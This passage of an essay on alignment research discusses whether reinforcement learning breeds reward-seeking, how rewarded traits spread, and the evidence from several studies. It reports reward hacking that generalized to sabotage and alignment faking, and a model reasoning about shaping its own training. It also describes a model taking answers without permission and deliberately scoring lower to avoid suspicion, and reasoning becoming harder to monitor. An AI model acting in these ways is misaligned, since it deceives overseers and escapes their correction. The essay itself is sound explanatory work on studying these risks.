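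It is unclear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by a researcher who writes as vigji, describes a course project that repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. It may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, but one failed replication can't show which. Neither o3 nor Olmo is generally more capable than people, and a system that was might notice that somebody had planted its beliefs.

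### What makes a trait spread in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to describe trends like this mathematically. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. They hope measurements will give people a shared basis for testing the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject.

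The basic mechanism needs only one line of algebra. Suppose a fraction f of a model's attempts at a task show some trait, such as guessing what the grader checks. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of R₁, and the others earn R₀. Take a simplified learner that makes each kind of attempt more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. With a learning rate of ε, one update changes f by

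ε × f × (1 − f) × (R₁ − R₀).

If ε is 0.1 and a trait adds 0.5 to the reward, the trait's frequency rises by about 0.05 percentage points per update when it appears in 1 per cent of attempts, and by 1.25 points when it appears in half of them. A trait that never appears is not reinforced, however useful it would have been, just as selection could not favour squirrels that planned for winter until some existed.

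Suppose training consists of 1,000 such updates. At first, a trick that works on one kind of task appears in one attempt in a hundred, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards appears in one in a million. If there is only one kind of task, both become more common relative to ordinary attempts at the same rate, so the trick stays 10,000 times as common as the habit. With 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gains from about ten updates and stays rare, while the habit gains from every update and appears in more than half of all attempts after fewer than 300 updates.

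Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is extremely unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is a problem for critics who rely on varied training as a remedy. Adding blue doors to a maze stops a system from learning to seek red things, but not from learning to seek whatever the grader scores.

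For organisms that reproduce asexually, biologists use nearly the same formula, with fitness in place of reward and the result divided by average fitness. The resemblance is weaker for what carries the traits, because each organism has its own genome, whereas all of a model's behaviours share one set of weights. Rewarding one behaviour can therefore strengthen others that nobody rewarded. Genes close together on a chromosome show a milder version of this effect, because offspring usually inherit them together. What spreads inside a network is also harder to identify than a gene. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) adopts the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation that influences an AI's actions and can gain or lose influence through selection.

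Both sides accept that rewarded traits spread, so the arithmetic doesn't support one over the other. The same arithmetic would apply to a system of any ability, but researchers have to recognise a trait before they can count how often it appears. If a system is better than people at concealing its reasons, researchers might count the wrong trait.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a clear case of training that strengthened behaviour nobody had rewarded. They gave a model documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before its tests can fail. Then they trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such tricks could work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users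 and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

The attempt to correct the misbehavior is more relevant to the warning, because it produced the kind of shallow fix that Rob Bensinger warned about. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent.

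Other remedies worked much better. Two of them were preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied. The strangest was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to be the sort of system that does forbidden things, much as we learn more about a person's character from a broken promise than from a bluff at poker. Højmark and colleagues describe this last remedy as partial, and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

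The experiment showed, as the warning predicted, that a fault can survive an obvious correction and appear in new conditions. The critics can point out that the researchers found the fault, learned something about its cause and mostly removed it. But the researchers had set out to create the fault and had a good idea of where to look. The model was also not capable enough to hide its sabotage from them, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same success with a model that could.

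Anthropic has described a more ordinary version of the problem. Its researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of their tests of misbehaviour by AI agents. The model scored better on that test, but separate automated audits found no less misalignment than before. Such training can therefore do harm, because it makes the test less reliable without making the model better aligned.

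A goal could also survive because the model protects it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that its current actions may affect how training changes it. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. A schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes would need the same ability, but this alone is far from enough to make a model scheme.

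### When good behaviour spreads

The best evidence for the critics comes from training models to behave well instead of rewarding cheating. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads the way cheating did. They had a language model write realistic conversations that each call for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

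The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, and trained a comparison model for the same amount on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of the project, and its results across all 53 were better by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the new model did significantly worse on 3. In one example, a student had lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes. The comparison model suggested plausible figures labelled as illustrative, while the new model told the student not to invent numbers and to hand in an incomplete but honest report.

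The most striking result came from a model whose 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 other tests, 14 of them significantly. None of the health conversations were about programming, yet on coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This was a large improvement, although the score was still poor.

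The researchers also trained a model on the full set of conversations but rewarded it instead for being helpful and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas the model rewarded for the good traits had improved on seven. The benefit therefore came from what the developers chose to reward, and not just from the subject matter of the conversations. Natural selection made no such choice, so the result supports MacAskill's view that developers' control over training matters.

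The good traits also persisted under pressure. When the researchers told the comparison model to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model with the new training fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to give harmful medical advice. The score on a general test of misalignment then dropped by 0.36 for a model that had had no reinforcement learning, and by 0.08 for the model with good traits. That second comparison is less convincing, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of this resistance. The resistance would also be undesirable in a model that had picked up bad traits.

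Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with their own data. The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

Other work suggests that developers can influence how a model generalizes from ambiguous training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. As the warning assumes, the alignment training didn't determine the values by itself. But the developers had another way to determine them, and nobody had one for early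 humans. Anthropic similarly found that training on documents about the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment in situations quite unlike those in the documents.

Altogether, this is good evidence against the idea that a virtue learned in training will usually fail to extend far beyond that training. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a reward-seeking model would also do well on tests of good behaviour if it recognised them as tests, and training on health conversations could teach it that graders reward honesty. Running the contrastive experiment on Jagadeesh and colleagues' models would help distinguish these explanations. Their method also relies on graders that can recognise a good answer, as they usually can when the question is about hay fever or a lab report. If a system understood medicine far better than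 its graders, the same training might reward answers that only look honest.

### Looking inside

One advantage MacAskill claims for developers is that they can look inside an AI, at least partly. If they could read a model's goals directly, they would not need to infer them from its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking a network into parts and explaining how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

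Translating a model's internal activity into words has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first takes activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text, and describes them in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because a poor one leads to a poor reconstruction. However, a description could allow a good reconstruction and still mislead a human reader.

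Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still provide evidence relevant to the dispute about goals. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of its grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. But a model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it, and no tool can yet produce a dependable list of a model's goals. The critics are right that developers have information that evolution lacked, but it isn't yet enough to rule out the proxy goals that the warning predicts.

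Until now developers have relied heavily on the simpler method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This sometimes works very well. In one case, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, explaining that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. If this continues, developers may lose this way of learning why a model acts as it does before the harder method is ready to replace it.
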